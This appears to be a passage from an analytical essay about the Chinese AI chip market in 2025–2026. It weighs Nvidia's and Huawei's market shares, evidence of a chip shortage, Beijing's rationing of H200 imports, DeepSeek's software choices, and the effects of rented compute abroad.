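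Other estimates differ. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the market in 2025 and forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% in 2026 while Huawei's rose to 50%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The difference may be because Bernstein measures sales by value or leaves out the weaker cards. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that Nvidia's share was hard to count but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia.

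### Signs that chipmakers could have sold more

Huawei raised the price of its 950DT in 2026, which a company that lacks customers does not usually do. Rising memory costs explain part of the increase, but customers evidently had few better options.

Smaller companies also benefited from the shortage. Biren, a Chinese chip designer, said in May that cloud companies could not keep up with demand for AI services and so were keen to test new Chinese processors, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). In June a Tencent executive said the company would install more Chinese chips in the second half of the year.

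Moore Threads' revenue was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, up 147% and more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Its gross profit grew more slowly, implying that its gross margin fell from about 69% to 57%. Either higher memory costs or discounts to win customers could explain the fall, so these results are weaker evidence of a shortage than Huawei's prices.

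Applications for American licences suggest that even a full quota of H200s would not have met demand. If only a third of the applications reflected real demand, that demand would still exceed the estimated cap. The comparison is imperfect because some applicants may have planned to buy fewer Ascend chips if they got H200s.

Liang reported that lower-tier capacity is underused, which is a sign of weak demand for the poorest chips. Some Chinese cards are bought but little used. An H20 or another modest Nvidia card is more likely to displace one of these than to displace a 950DT.

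The shortage may not last. Morgan Stanley forecast in October that Chinese companies would ship 4.8 million AI chips in 2027 and that China would meet 68% of its own needs that year, up from 45% in 2026. At the 2025 average performance per chip, those chips would provide about 1.7 million H100e. If supply catches up with demand, imports that only added to China's total in 2026 could start to displace Chinese chips, which would strengthen Huang's argument.

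### Why Beijing refused chips during a shortage

If Nvidia's chips mostly added to China's total, Beijing reduced the country's chip supply by keeping them out. McGuire concluded in 2025 that refusing the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. IFP also thought the restrictions would probably be brief or limited in scope, because China could not sustain them and still meet local demand.

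The next year, Washington offered the much better H200, and Beijing kept most of those out too. Beijing could still have been holding out for Blackwells, but if it only wanted a better offer, it had less reason to turn away 600,000 chips that Chinese companies wanted. It seems to have been willing to accept a shortage to reserve future demand for Chinese chipmakers, reduce dependence on Washington, or both.

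Beijing's rationing policy in 2026 fits the displacement argument closely. By reserving H200s for work that Chinese chips could not do, officials were trying to admit the imports that added most to China's computing power and keep out those that might replace Huawei's Ascend chips. IFP had also suggested that Beijing might admit more American chips once Huawei had sold everything it could make.

Huawei and its rivals therefore had a protected market whether or not Washington approved the H200. Beijing decided how many American chips Huawei's customers received, so American approval could not take many of those customers away. This is the opponents' best evidence about demand.

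### Software experience

DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after it failed to train on Ascends is the best evidence for Nvidia's argument that access to its chips slows China's own chip industry. Without Nvidia chips, DeepSeek would have had to wait, train a smaller model or work with Huawei until the Ascends could train the model it wanted. Access to Nvidia chips probably delayed the training software that Chinese chips still need.

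Access to Nvidia chips did not stop DeepSeek from adapting its models for inference on Chinese chips. Hugging Face points out that the number format DeepSeek used for V3.1 in August 2025 was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. For V3.2, DeepSeek wrote some of its programs in TileLang, a programming language that works on several makers' chips. DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia chips, but it probably made these changes because it expected to need Chinese chips to serve its users.

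Such tools also weaken the hold Nvidia has on developers through its software. Tom's Hardware reports that Baidu's Kunlunxin has software that translates CUDA programs to run on its own chips. A developer can then keep using CUDA and buy fewer Nvidia chips. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip unit, says that software was the main obstacle for Ascend two years ago but that leading AI developers now care much less about CUDA. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and training on Ascends still takes a lot of extra engineering.

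### Two governments pushing in the same direction

Hugging Face found that Chinese chip production sped up as American controls tightened. That does not show how much the controls caused, because several other things changed at the same time:

- DeepSeek's R1 greatly increased interest in running Chinese models in early 2025.
- Beijing began a new round of spending on AI infrastructure that year, and many local data-centre projects came with an implicit instruction to buy Chinese.
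- Beijing began discouraging H20 purchases within weeks of Washington allowing them again.
- Huawei was using up Taiwanese logic dies and Korean memory that it had obtained earlier, so it could ship more chips whatever happened to the H20.

The two governments' effects are easiest to separate in April to July 2025, when only Washington was blocking the H20. But three months is too short to show the effect on China's chip industry, because making and packaging an advanced chip takes about that long and companies could still use the H20s they had already received. Only Beijing blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, but that chip was too weak to show what would happen with one that customers badly wanted.

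American export controls also affect Huawei in opposite ways. Controls on finished chips give it more potential customers, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many it can supply. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the equipment controls were crucial to keeping America's lead. IFP wants to tighten them by banning all sales to China of the immersion DUV machines used for AI chips. A ban on Nvidia sales helps Huawei little in the short run if those controls hold, but if they fail, it gives Huawei a large market just as the company becomes able to serve it.

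### Rented chips

Rentals could affect China's chip industry in the same ways as imports, but Beijing cannot ration them at the border. The roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rented probably took few sales from Huawei while it was short of memory. But renting let Alibaba and ByteDance train on familiar Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Without it, they might have joined DeepSeek in adapting their software to Huawei's Ascend chips.

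Rented and imported chips can also substitute for each other. IFP accounted for the possibility that Chinese customers would leave American cloud companies once they could buy their own Nvidia chips, which would change neither Huawei's sales nor China's total capacity much. When Washington restricts rentals, companies that lose foreign capacity have more reason to ask Beijing for H200s or to buy smuggled Blackwells.

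They also have more reason to buy from Huawei, which would struggle to fill the orders. At September's price for the 950DT, the $1.2 billion that Tencent agreed to pay for access to 15,000 B200s in its Japanese deal would buy:

$1.2 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 32,000 chips, or about 16,000 H100e

Tencent would get less than half the computing power, even before paying for the rest of the servers. This one order would take a tenth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. If Chinese companies lost half their rented capacity, Huawei would have to raise its yearly output by almost 60% to replace it within a year.

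In the short run, restricting rentals will probably raise Ascend prices and demand for smuggled chips more than it raises Huawei's output. The longer-term effect could be larger, because firm orders from China's biggest internet companies would give Chinese memory makers a stronger reason to expand, and Huawei would gain customers who need its chips for frontier training.

The 17 February 2027 deadline for existing rentals may provide better evidence than the H20 ban did, because many companies could lose capacity at once. If Ascend prices then rise while shipments barely change, Huawei was already selling all it could make. A quick jump in shipments would suggest that Huawei had spare chips or factory time, although new memory production in China could also cause the jump.
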